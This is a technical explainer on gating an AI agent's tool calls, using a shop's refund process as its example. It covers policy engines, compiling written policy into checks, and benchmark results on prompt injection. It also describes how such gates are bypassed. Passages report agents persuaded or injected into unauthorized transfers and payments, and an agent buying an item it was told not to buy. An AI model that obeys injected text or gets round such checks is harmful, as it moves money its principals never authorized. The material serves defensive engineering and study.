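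MCP calls this exchange "step-up authorization", which is easy to confuse with step-up authentication. MCP's list of supported standards includes neither RFC 9396 nor RFC 9470. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an article by a company that sells login software, describes an agent that deletes a database using a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The server has no standard way to request a fresh login first, and asking for a wider scope would give the agent more access while the user may be away. WorkOS recommends a single-use approval tied to the user, the call's exact arguments and a new login. MCP lets a server pause a tool call and send the user to a web page, so the shop could ask for the new one-time code there.

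### Policy engines outside the agent

A shop can also buy or download the software that makes the decision. A policy engine compares each tool call with rules that developers keep outside the agent's code. Some engines can enforce "authenticate before refunding" and others can't, depending on what their rules can read:

| System | What a rule can read | Earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Cedar policies | caller, token fields, arguments, time of day | no |
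| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Dogwood policies | the same, plus the session's recorded calls and results | yes |
| Open Agent Passport 1.0 | the agent's signed permissions, arguments | no |
| ActGov | short records about the task, the call and its history | yes, in summary |
| GitLab tool governance | the user's role, the kind of tool | no |

**Cedar in AgentCore.** AgentCore is Amazon's cloud service for running agents. Its policy feature checks calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The feature left preview in March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Developers write the rules in Cedar, a policy language. The gateway allows a call only if a `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, a policy engine with no policies denies every call.

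AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a refund tool as its example, with sample code that lets only a user named John process refunds, and only for amounts below $500. The rule has no condition on earlier calls, and plain Cedar can't express one. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar returns the same decision for identical requests, whatever happened before them. For example, a request for 80 euros on order 4417 can look identical before and after authentication.

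A Cedar rule can still depend on workflow state if the credential carries it. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes conditions that use fields of the caller's token. If the token names order 4417, a rule can require the call to name the same order. The software around Cedar can also supply workflow state. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes how that agent framework includes session data, such as the number of calls so far, in each request to Cedar.

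**Dogwood in AgentCore.** AWS has since published Dogwood, which extends Cedar with rules about earlier steps. The gateway records the calls and results in each session. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if a call approving the same stock and number of shares returned `approved: true` within the past hour. The shop could write a similar rule for the 250 euros on order 4530.

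The employee's approval might not be in the customer's session history, though. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the gateway keeps separate histories for different authenticated callers, even if they send the same session number. An employee who approves the refund from a staff account is a different caller, so the agent would have to look up the approval with a tool for the result to appear in the customer's session.

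In another AWS example, an agent is supposed to deploy software only after tests pass, but the rule as described requires only that the agent has called the test tool, so the agent could deploy even if the tests failed. A Dogwood rule can instead require a particular result, as the rule for selling shares does.

The program that calls the gateway chooses the session number, and a new number starts an empty history. This is safe for the authentication rule, because the gateway then blocks refunds until the customer authenticates again. But it also resets any limit on the number or total of refunds. Even if the session number never changes, Dogwood can't enforce a monthly limit per customer, because its longest time window is 24 hours.

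Limits can also fail when calls arrive together. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 limit. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. AWS's tools for mathematically analysing Cedar policies don't work on rules that depend on history.

**Open Agent Passport.** Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes a signed "passport" that lists what an agent may do and its limits. Before each call, a checker goes through these steps:

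1. It checks that the passport is active and lists this kind of action.
2. It finds the rules for the action and checks that the agent's identity has enough verification behind it.
3. It compares the call's arguments with the limits.

The checker denies the call if any step fails or it can't find the rules. The median check takes 53 milliseconds on the server.

The sample refund rules check the amount, currency and reason code but don't require an order number or a customer, so they can't distinguish order 4417 from order 4471. The checker also evaluates each call separately, so it can't add up the day's payments to enforce the sample passport's $25,000 daily limit. Uchibeke acknowledges that many small transfers could together exceed a total limit, and a draft of version 1.1 adds running totals.

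In a public contest, people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. They succeeded in 74.6 percent of 788 attempts when the policy allowed most transfers. Under the strictest policy, which listed no permitted actions and set a $0 limit, all 879 attempts failed. The result confirms that a persuaded model can't get past the check, but that policy would also stop every legitimate transfer. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software and ran the contest.

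*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a permission for each task. The system derives the smallest set of tools and resources the task needs from the user's original request, and blocks everything else. Within this boundary, two more sets of rules apply. Hard invariants always hold, such as a ban on sending data out because of text an attacker injected. Procedural obligations require a further step when something is uncertain, such as whether the call has the right target.

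ActGov reduces each call and its history to short records with a fixed set of possible values, such as whether a required user approval is still missing. Ordinary code fills in some records, and a language model fills in those that require interpreting text, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Fixed rules then decide on the call using these records instead of the whole conversation, but a wrong record can still lead to a wrong decision.

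Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a prompt-injection benchmark where agents often have to find the right target in outside material. A language model drafted the rules from part of each benchmark, and people reviewed them. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the remaining part:

| Measurement | No defence | ActGov | ActGov with the other benchmark's rules |
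|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without attack | 87.8% | 75.5% | 22.4% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed without attack | 76.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| AgentDyn, successful attacks | 8.6% | 0.7% | 0% |

ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks. With rules from the other benchmark, the agent completed very few of them, so a shop would need rules based on its own tasks.

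ActGov also assumes that the user is trustworthy and that attacks come from material the agent reads, but in a refund chat the user may be the attacker. If a stranger asks for a refund on order 4417, the request makes `issue_refund` part of the task. The shop would have to base the task's permission on the authenticated customer and the order instead of the request.

Many companies control tools only by role. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature of its software development platform, lets administrators set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny". The setting depends on the user's role and on whether the tool reads, writes or deletes. GitLab hides denied tools from the agent. If a persistent error prevents GitLab from determining the rules, the agent receives no tools.

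None of the settings depends on what has happened in the conversation. If the shop set `issue_refund` to "Always Allow", the agent could use it before authentication, while "Always Deny" would block it even afterwards. "Always Ask" shows the user an approval card, which makes sense when the user is a developer responsible for the code. In the shop's chat, customers would be approving their own refunds.

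### Signed payment mandates

Online shopping is also starting to use credentials that record a person's consent. One is the payment mandate, a signed record of what a customer has authorized an agent to buy. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) discusses the need for such records in connection with Google's Agent Payments Protocol. In its example, a customer tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer receives a valid token that the customer may have approved weeks earlier, but the instruction not to buy stays with the company that runs the agent.

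In the design that Fortune describes, this company turns the request into specific limits, the customer approves them, and the company signs a record linking the customer's account, the agent and the task. The retailer and the payment service can then verify who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it. The signature doesn't prove that the limits match what the customer meant, or that the company's login and approval screen worked properly. To prove that a charge belongs to the task, the retailer's and payment service's records must also refer to the same mandate.

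A mandate protects whoever's money the agent spends. A refund spends the shop's money, so a mandate signed for customer 208 would prove only that the customer wants the 80 euros. The shop consents to the payment through the authorizer's signature on the refund token.

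## Turning a written policy into gates

Somebody has to translate a written policy into conditions that code can check, and the translation can go wrong even when every sentence in the policy is clear to a person. For example, a shop's policy might begin with "Authenticate the customer before taking any action." Authenticating the customer is itself an action, so a gate that applies the rule literally would block it, and no conversation could continue after the greeting.

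### A rule that blocks its own precondition

The literal gate blocks all four of the shop's tools until the customer has authenticated. Customer 208 asks for an 80-euro refund and types a correct one-time code. The model calls `authenticate_customer`, but the gate blocks the call because the customer has not authenticated yet. If the model tries again or looks up the order instead, the gate blocks that call for the same reason.

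A rule deadlocks like this when it guards every tool that could make its condition true. The repair is to remove those tools from the guarded set and keep guarding the rest. Here only `authenticate_customer` can make the condition true, so the repaired rule guards the other three.

The repaired rule still blocks `search_policy`, so a visitor who only wants to know how long returns take has to log in first. The policy's wording requires this, though the shop probably didn't intend it. It also requires a login before a transfer to an employee, which matters most to customers who can't log in. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) wrote a login rule for the retail domain of τ²-Bench that exempts the authentication tools, transfers to a person and a calculator. Code can find the deadlock, but the shop has to decide which tools to exempt.

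In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate the same retail policy and encountered the deadlock. The policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start, by e-mail address or by name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that look up customers by those details. Four of its 53 proposed rules for retail had this defect.

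### The four passes of NOMOS

NOMOS is a compiler, a program that translates one language into another. It turns policy text into rules that a gate can run. Each rule has a condition, a list of guarded tools, the policy sentence it came from and a type, which is either prohibition or precondition. The compiler works in four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause.
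3. Ordinary code checks the proposed rules, and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

The second pass used Gemma 4 26B, which a company can run on its own servers. The model goes through the policy five times, and NOMOS keeps a rule only if it appears in a majority of the runs. The model has to choose each condition from a list that people wrote in advance, such as "the ticket is basic economy", and can use it only in the form "block when …". In an earlier version without this limit, some rules came out reversed and blocked what the policy permits.

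People also prepare two tables, which show what tools can satisfy each condition and what arguments the condition reads. The third pass compares every proposed rule with these tables and with the tools' own descriptions. It found these defects:

| Defect | What it would look like in the refund example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that satisfies it | `authenticate_customer` requires authentication | 0 | 4 |
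| A read-only tool requires confirmation | the customer has to say yes before `get_order` | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument the tool lacks | a limit on the amount applies to `search_policy` | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can satisfy the condition | the rule requires a login, but there is no login tool | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "all tools" and nothing narrows it | the 30-day limit applies to every tool | 11 | 2 |
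| Total | | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

Most of the proposed rules were duplicates from the five runs. After merging the duplicates and dropping the rejected rules, NOMOS had 10 rules for the airline and 5 for retail.

Every rule in the table names real tools, so nothing looks wrong until the gate runs. Yu and colleagues switched off all the third pass's checks on a separate set of proposals to see what would happen without them. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its airline rules required a login before any of the 14 tools, but the airline has no login tool, so the gate would have refused every call.

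The third pass checks one rule at a time, so it can miss circular conditions across two rules, such as when one requires `get_order` before `search_policy` and the other requires the reverse. A developer can find these by starting with no facts, marking every tool the gates allow, adding the facts those tools can produce, and repeating until nothing changes. If `issue_refund` never becomes available, the rules are deadlocked.

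### Testing rules on old conversations

A rule can pass all of these checks and still block the wrong calls. The telecom policy in τ²-Bench contains the instruction "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". During development, NOMOS turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying the rules over recorded conversations of an agent without gates. For each combination of rule and tool, their software counts how many calls in successful conversations the gate would have refused. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, but none of the 44 calls to reactivate a phone line, which it also guarded. The right fix was therefore to remove the rule only from the payment request tool.

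The replay needs no model calls or invented test cases, so a shop with old transcripts could run it cheaply. But it flags a rule only when the refusal rate reaches 90 percent. None of the final airline or retail rules reached that threshold, although one would have refused 5 of 6 bookings. A high rate also doesn't prove that a rule is wrong, since a successful conversation can contain a forbidden call.

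A low rate doesn't prove that a rule is right, either. The airline policy forbids changing basic economy flights but lets these passengers upgrade their cabin. The compiled rule blocked both, and the replay didn't flag the error. Yu and colleagues found it by having another model review individual refusals and then checking its verdicts against the records. Their own hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules couldn't reveal it.

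### Results on τ²-Bench

The agent in the main experiment was also Gemma 4 26B. Yu and colleagues counted violations against the reference rules (16 for the airline and 11 for retail), not the compiled rules that the gate enforced.

| Measurement | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, violations among state-changing calls that ran | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail, violations among state-changing calls that ran | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
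| Airline, tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Airline, pass^5 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Retail, tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Airline, tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% |
| Retail, tasks completed without a violation | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline agent made a third as many state-changing calls with gates as without them. The gates blocked 226 attempts, which the table leaves out because they never ran. In retail, the number of calls hardly changed, so the lower violation rate there can't be explained by the agent making fewer calls.

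The airline success rate needs more caution. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, success rose from 22.8 to 46.8 percent with gating, while state-changing calls fell from 413 to 28 in 250 conversations. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should refuse, so an agent that never changed a record could in principle complete 48 percent of the tasks, about the same as the gated agent. The gates clearly prevented forbidden changes, but these figures don't show that passengers entitled to a change were more likely to get it.

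**One "yes" for several changes.** Both policies require the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" first. If the agent announces two changes together and the customer says yes once, it's unclear whether that covers both. NOMOS requires a new "yes" for every call. If one "yes" can cover all the changes announced together, the violation rates become:

| | Without gates | With gates |
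|---|---|---|
| Airline | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The reductions are still large, but under this reading the gates barely change the share of tasks the retail agent completes without a violation (47.1 percent without gates and 47.8 percent with them). Palumbo and colleagues read their airline rules even more loosely, accepting a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even if it was about a different reservation.

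This one clause caused 61 percent of the gate's refusals in the airline domain and 84 percent in retail, so a shop should settle its meaning before compiling it. In one conversation under the strict reading, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the passenger's "yes". The agent then gave up and transferred the passenger to a person.

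With one exception, the remaining violations happened where no compiled rule applied. All three in the airline domain concerned baggage charges. In retail, 21 of the 40 fell under two clauses, on where refunds may go and on exchanging an item for itself, for which NOMOS had produced no rule. Another 14 involved missing confirmations, mostly because the confirmation rule didn't cover the tool for changing a customer's address. The other five were changes to orders that the agent hadn't looked up.

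The missing refund rule would stop the 80 euros for order 4417 from going to a new card. A missing rule produces no error message, so the shop would notice only by comparing the compiled rules with the policy clause by clause. Even the reference rules lacked both clauses until an audit, and adding them raised the retail violation rate with gates from 3.3 to 6.9 percent.

### Results on AgentDojo

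AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one page for each of its four settings. NOMOS compiled the banking page into three rules:

- The agent may pay only recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history.
- A new password must come from the user.
- The agent may not make a change that the user hasn't asked for.

Each of the 144 banking cases ran twice. Without gates, the attacker succeeded in 134 of the 288 runs. With gates, the agent attempted the attacker's call in 122 runs, and the gate blocked it every time, so no money reached the attacker's account.

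In 8 of the 288 runs, however, the agent sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before. The first rule allows this because the recipient is in the history, and the third counts any payment to a known recipient as requested. A refund gate could have the same gap, because checking that the money goes back to the original card doesn't show that the customer asked for a refund.

The gates also blocked legitimate work, and how much depended on the setting:

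| Setting | Successful attacks, without gates | With gates | Ordinary tasks completed, without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In Slack, users ask the agent to do things like summarize an article a colleague has linked to. The user hasn't given the link's address, and an attacker's link also comes from a message, so the rule blocks both. Bank customers more often name the person they want to pay. The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance. Four of the five successful attacks in travel only required the agent to recommend a hotel in its reply, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

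Palumbo and colleagues found a similar tradeoff across all four settings with GPT-4o. Adding rules about where an action and its arguments came from reduced successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but it also reduced ordinary tasks completed from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. Both with and without these rules, the runtime repeated the user's request after each round of tool results.

Yu and colleagues also reran Progent, a system that Tianneng Shi and colleagues published in 2025. In its automatic version, a model writes a new set of permissions for each task based on the user's request. Both systems used Gemma 4 26B on the same banking tasks:

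| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

All 16 successful attacks on Progent came in tasks where the user's request, such as "pay the bill", didn't name the recipient's account. Permissions based on such a request can't rule out the attacker's account. NOMOS stopped the attacks in these tasks, but it also blocked a legitimate payment to an account that appeared only in the bill.

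The conditions of the comparison favour NOMOS in several ways. Progent's developers reported no successful attacks with hand-written policies, but their public code doesn't include those policies. With automatically written policies, they reported that 1.0 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.6 percent in this rerun. Yu and colleagues had also revised their banking policy after seeing ordinary runs of the same tasks. The 8.3-point difference in tasks completed when there was no attack could be due to chance, since there are only 16 tasks. Yu and colleagues work for a company, Corners, that isn't releasing the compiler, so others can inspect the rules but can't regenerate them.

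### Other ways to get from policy to gate

NOMOS removes rules that can't work, but it can't prove that a working rule means the same as the policy sentence it came from. The other methods don't prove this either, though some of them prove more about the code.

The simplest method is for a programmer to read the policy and write the gates, as Reddy and colleagues did for the airline. An audit found that most of one gate's rejections were wrong. Compiled rules did better than hand-written ones in the NOMOS experiment, where the agent completed 47.6 percent of airline tasks under the 10 compiled rules and 42.8 percent under the 16 hand-written ones. A model can also write a first draft for people to correct. *LEANGUARD* (2026) took this approach with three τ²-Bench policies. The parts that tools can enforce came to 45 rules, or 583 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

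Naama Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) have a model write guard code for each tool and rewrite it until it passes a set of tests. Their software derives these tests from examples that a model has also written. The tests catch many programming errors, but if the model misreads "30 days" as 30 working days in both the code and the examples, the tests will pass.

In *VeriGuard* (2025), a model turns a written safety request into policy code and a formal statement of what the code must do. A verifier then proves that the code satisfies the statement for every possible input, which a set of tests doesn't do. The proof is valid however good the model is, but a weaker model may write a statement that doesn't match the policy. If the statement allows 60 days where the policy allows 30, the verifier can still prove that the code satisfies the statement.

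Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, uses Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from recorded ones. A refund rule could look like this:

```
Deny(a) :- is_tool(a, "issue_refund"), not Authenticated().
```

In FORGE, a Datalog rule can block a refund if no authentication is on record. A reference monitor, a component that every protected action has to pass through, evaluates the rules before each call. FORGE guarantees that a denied action never runs, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the recorded facts are accurate. People can write the rules themselves or have a model translate the policy, but the translation is not guaranteed to be correct. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every requirement in the policy has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement.

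Solvers can do two different jobs. Winston, Winston and Just (2026) translate a policy into logical constraints, with a model's help and human guidance, and a solver then checks each call while the agent works. In ActGov, Zhang and colleagues use the solver before deployment to look for a counterexample:

∃ *r*, *v*: rules(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬safe(*r*, *v*).

Here *r* is a possible situation, *v* is the decision to allow or deny, and "safe" is a property the developers require, such as "no refund above 200 euros runs without approval". If the solver finds no such pair, the property holds in every situation the system's records can describe, but the developers still have to think of the property themselves.

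PolicyGuard uses a second model instead of fixed rules. Before each state-changing call, this model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist generated by another model. It then allows the call, or blocks it and explains what is missing. This works for clauses that can't be written as code, but any single decision can be wrong.

| Method | What it establishes | What can still be wrong | Extra model calls while the agent works |
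|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written gates | only what reviewers check | the programmer's reading of the policy | none |
| NOMOS | no rule has the defects it checks for | the meaning of a rule, missing clauses | none |
| Generated code with tests | the code passes the tests | untested cases, misreadings in code and tests | none |
| VeriGuard | the code satisfies its formal statement | the formal statement | one per check, to supply the arguments |
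| FORGE | denied actions never run, under its two conditions | the translation | none, unless a rule asks for one |
| Solver at each call | the call satisfies the encoded constraints | the encoding | none |
| PolicyGuard | nothing for certain | any decision | one per state-changing call |

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with Zwerdling and colleagues' generated code on the airline tasks. The table gives pass^4:

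| Agent | No check | Generated code | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The generated code blocked between 71 and 79 percent of the state-changing calls that agents attempted. On tasks that required a change, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^4 dropped from 50 to 19 percent. The code doesn't receive the conversation, and its fixed error messages often led agents to retry blindly, while PolicyGuard gave them a next step.

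The second model takes time, however. Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and found no significant difference in task success between it and their compiled gates, but conversations took 74 percent longer with PolicyGuard. When they used a small local model as the checker, pass^5 was 16 percent, half the gates' score. FORGE typically needs less than a millisecond per decision. With it, average success across three stronger agents rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent in the airline domain and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent in retail.

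For refunds, the shop could therefore have a model draft the rules, have a person compare them with the policy, and then run the deadlock checks and the replay. The few rules that protect `issue_refund` are short enough to review by hand. A formal proof would be more useful for a large set of rules that interact.

### Clauses that need judgement

Kang and colleagues divide τ²-Bench's airline policy into 43 requirements and argue that a check limited to the call's arguments can't decide 29 of them. By their labels, 10 of those 29 need only a lookup in the airline's records, which most gates can do. Code can therefore decide 24 of the 43 requirements from data, including the 14 that depend on arguments alone.

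The other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation, but many of them don't need judgement. For example, the runtime can request confirmation that a customer has agreed to a change and record the answer. Judgement is necessary when two careful employees with the same facts could disagree, as they might about whether a payment is "reasonable" or a case is "exceptional".

| Clause in a refund policy | What decides it | What the shop can build |
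|---|---|---|
| "within 30 days of delivery" | the order record | a gate that compares dates |
| "after the customer confirms" | the customer's answer | a question from the runtime about this refund |
| "unless the delay was our fault" | the courier's messages | a model that labels the cause, and an employee who approves the exception |
| "a reasonable goodwill payment" | judgement | a fixed maximum, with approval above it |
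| "in exceptional cases" | judgement | an employee's approval |
| "explain refusals politely" | the agent's wording | an instruction, and reviews of past chats |

When a policy uses a vague word, the first step is to ask the policy's owner whether a precise limit could replace it. If "a reasonable goodwill payment" becomes "up to 15 euros, once per order", a gate can enforce it. A fixed limit will sometimes give a customer too little or too much, but for small amounts that may cost less than having an employee consider each case.

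Keyword searches are a poor way to judge what a user has requested. In the AgentDojo travel setting, one NOMOS rule requires the user to have requested a calendar entry, but its code only looks for verbs such as "update" or "pay" in the user's messages. An injected entry got through because the user had asked the agent to send an e-mail. The gate also blocked a user's genuine request to "add an event" because it contained none of the listed verbs.

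A model interprets such requests better than a keyword list does, and the shop can limit the damage when it's wrong by letting it choose only from a fixed set of values, as in ActGov. For a late parcel, these could be "shop", "courier", "customer" and "unclear". How the code combines the model's answer with the other conditions also matters:

- allow = fixed rules ∧ model's approval
- allow = fixed rules ∨ model's approval

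In the first version, a customer who persuades the model still can't get a refund that the fixed rules forbid, but in the second they can. An exception such as "unless the delay was our fault" is of the second kind because it permits what the 30-day rule forbids, so the model shouldn't grant it alone, except perhaps for small amounts.

In one FORGE example, a model can only block. An assistant tells a manager when someone is free, and a model checks each reply before it goes out. If the reply reveals why the person is busy, such as a medical appointment, the assistant has to rewrite it. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a single missed detail would breach the person's privacy.

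Customers can also mislead a model that judges their requests. The agent with PolicyGuard handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly in all four attempts, but only 21 when simulated passengers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request. The agent without PolicyGuard managed 18 in both cases. Training the judge on the company's own rules helps to some extent. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on tool calls whose results they had recorded. The guard model reduced successful attacks by 40 to 44 percent compared with putting the policy in the prompt.

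An employee should still decide on large or irreversible payments. The employee needs to see the customer's own evidence, because the agent could repeat a false claim as fact in a summary.

Policy clauses about what the agent writes need a different safeguard. If the agent promises customer 208 a refund that the gate later blocks, the shop has still made that promise, even though no forbidden call ran. The runtime can reduce this risk by checking eligibility as soon as the agent looks up the order and giving the model the result before it replies.

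## How gates are bypassed

A gate that encodes the refund policy correctly can still fail to prevent a wrong refund, because it depends on the software around it. The payment system may accept requests that never pass through the gate, or the authentication record the gate reads may be false. Most of these problems long predate AI agents, so they have known fixes.

Many of the problems appear in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of types of software flaw. *CWE-841* describes the general case, in which software requires users to perform several steps in a certain order but doesn't enforce that order. One example is a file server where people should log in before doing anything else. The code checks login and ownership before it sends a file, but it lists the contents of any directory for anyone who asks. The fix adds the same two checks to the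 listing command.

That mistake is easy to miss because the check works. The developer attached it to one command, but several commands can access the same files. A shop makes the same mistake if it guards `issue_refund` but not the other ways to pay out money.

### Another route to the money

MITRE's *CWE-288* covers software that requires authentication on one path but has another path without it. For example, web developers often assume that users can reach a program only through its front screen, but users can also request the program directly. In the entry's sample code, a chip checks who is writing to a protected memory location but doesn't check writes to a copy at a second address, and writing to the copy changes the original. The fix adds the second address to the check.

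To find such paths, the shop should start from the effect (a customer receives money) and list everything that can produce it:

| Route | Why a gate on `issue_refund` misses it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| store credit or a goodwill payment | a different tool pays out | give each such tool its own precondition |
| cancelling a pre-order | the nightly script refunds it later | check ownership and eligibility before the cancellation |
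| a general web or code tool | the agent can send its own request to the payment service | keep the payment credential and the service's network out of the tool's reach |
| a second agent | it has its own refund tool, without the gate | make both agents use the same gate |

The pre-order route is the hardest to notice, because no refund call appears in the conversation and the money moves hours later.

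MITRE recommends sending all access through a single choke point and checking permission there every time. For refunds, the payment service is that point, provided that it accepts only tokens from the refund authorizer. A check in the agent's runtime works only if the runtime calls the checker before every tool call, which Uchibeke lists among the assumptions of the Open Agent Passport. If a developer adds a tool through some other part of the code, calls to that tool may skip the checker, even if the rules are correct.

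### A login record that the client could change

Winter-Smith (2018), in *Technical Advisory*, describes a flaw in libssh, a code library for SSH, the protocol that people use to log in to remote computers. A normal login has three steps:

1. The user's computer (the client) sends a login request.
2. The server checks the user's credentials.
3. The server marks the session as authenticated and sends the client a success message.

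The libssh library contained the code for both the client and the server. When a message arrived, the server passed it to the function for that type of message without checking whether a client should be sending it. The function for success messages was meant for the client, but it also ran on the server, where it marked the session as authenticated. The project confirmed in its release notice that a client could therefore get in without credentials by sending the success message itself.

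The server had a working gate, which checked that the session was authenticated before opening a channel for the user's commands. The design was secure only if a successful login was the only way to mark a session as authenticated, and it was not.

The repair, released in October 2018, added a filter that runs before any of these functions and rejects a message if its type is not allowed in the session's current state. The change was large, with 785 lines added to one file for the filter and another 500 for its tests, according to Debian's *Package* page for libssh.

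Not every server that used the library was open to the bypass. Some developers kept their own session record, and Winter-Smith points out that the false login never created it, so those servers might fail to work. The refund authorizer benefits from a similar separation if it reads the login from the identity service instead of a field in the chat.

The shop could recreate the flaw if its runtime accepts an event named "authentication succeeded" from any sender, because a customer's app could then send one. The runtime should accept the event only from the identity service, only for this chat, and only while a login is in progress. (A field that the model can set has the same weakness, with the model in the client's place.)

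### Weak evidence of identity

A record can come from the right software and still rest on poor evidence. ServiceNow sells software that companies use for internal support, including Virtual Agent, a chat assistant that files tickets and resets passwords. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, reports on a flaw in how it identified the people who wrote to it from other chat programs. The security company AppOmni had found that two checks established much less than the design required:

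| Check | What the design inferred | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| the message carries the right secret | an approved program sent it | the sender had a secret that was the same in every installation |
| the e-mail address matches an account | the owner of the account is writing | the sender knew the address |

ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* presents matching accounts by e-mail address as a convenience that saves Slack and Microsoft Teams users a manual step. This is reasonable if the chat program has verified the address and nobody else can send messages in the program's name. Once others knew the secret, the address was no longer evidence of who had sent a message.

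A flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform meant that someone without a login could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026). This could include starting AI agents that change records. Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of research, demonstrated the flaw by having an agent create a new account with administrator rights. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025 and disclosed the flaw in January 2026. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix.

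Knowles lists two immediate changes. New secrets closed the entry point, and removing a powerful example agent left an intruder with less to use. Neither change makes an e-mail address better evidence of identity, so AppOmni also recommends requiring a second form of authentication when the software links a chat user to an account.

Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs didn't show whether someone had impersonated the user, and suggested comparing the network address in the transaction logs with the user's usual one. For a refund, the shop should therefore record how the customer authenticated, because the customer number is the same whether or not the login is genuine.

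If `authenticate_customer` accepted an e-mail address and a postcode, a stranger who had seen a parcel label would already have one of the two. A one-time code is better evidence, but it shows only that the person can read messages sent to the address on file. If the agent can also change that address for someone who hasn't authenticated, a stranger can have the code sent to an address they control. Changing contact details therefore needs a check at least as strong as the one for refunds, and the shop might also block refunds for a few days after a change.

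### The right check on the wrong object

Sometimes a check passes on valid evidence about a different record. MITRE's *CWE-639* describes software that lets a user reach someone else's data by changing the number that identifies it. In its example, a screen shows customers their own invoices, but the code behind it fetches any invoice whose number it receives. An authentication check doesn't prevent this, because the customer has logged in. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as high.

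With an agent, the error doesn't even need an attacker, since the model can swap two digits and request a refund on order 4471.

MITRE's main fix is to check on every access that the user is allowed to use the record. For refunds, this is the binding condition. MITRE also suggests using a digital signature to make tampering detectable. `get_order` could return a signed reference to order 4417, and `issue_refund` could accept only signed references, so a mistyped reference would be invalid. But `get_order` would then have to check ownership. If it signs a reference to any order the model requests, the model can get a valid reference to order 4471.

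The wrong object can also be a payment. In *How to Shop for Free Online*, Wang, Chen and colleagues studied online stores that use a separate payment company, such as PayPal or Google Checkout. The store, the payment company and the customer's browser each hold part of the transaction's state, and the store must keep its part consistent with the other two. The Register (2011) reports that the two most popular programs for coordinating them could approve purchases for nothing or for a tiny fraction of the price. According to a summary of a later research grant on Grantome, a shopper could set an arbitrarily low price, shop for free after paying for one item, or avoid paying altogether.

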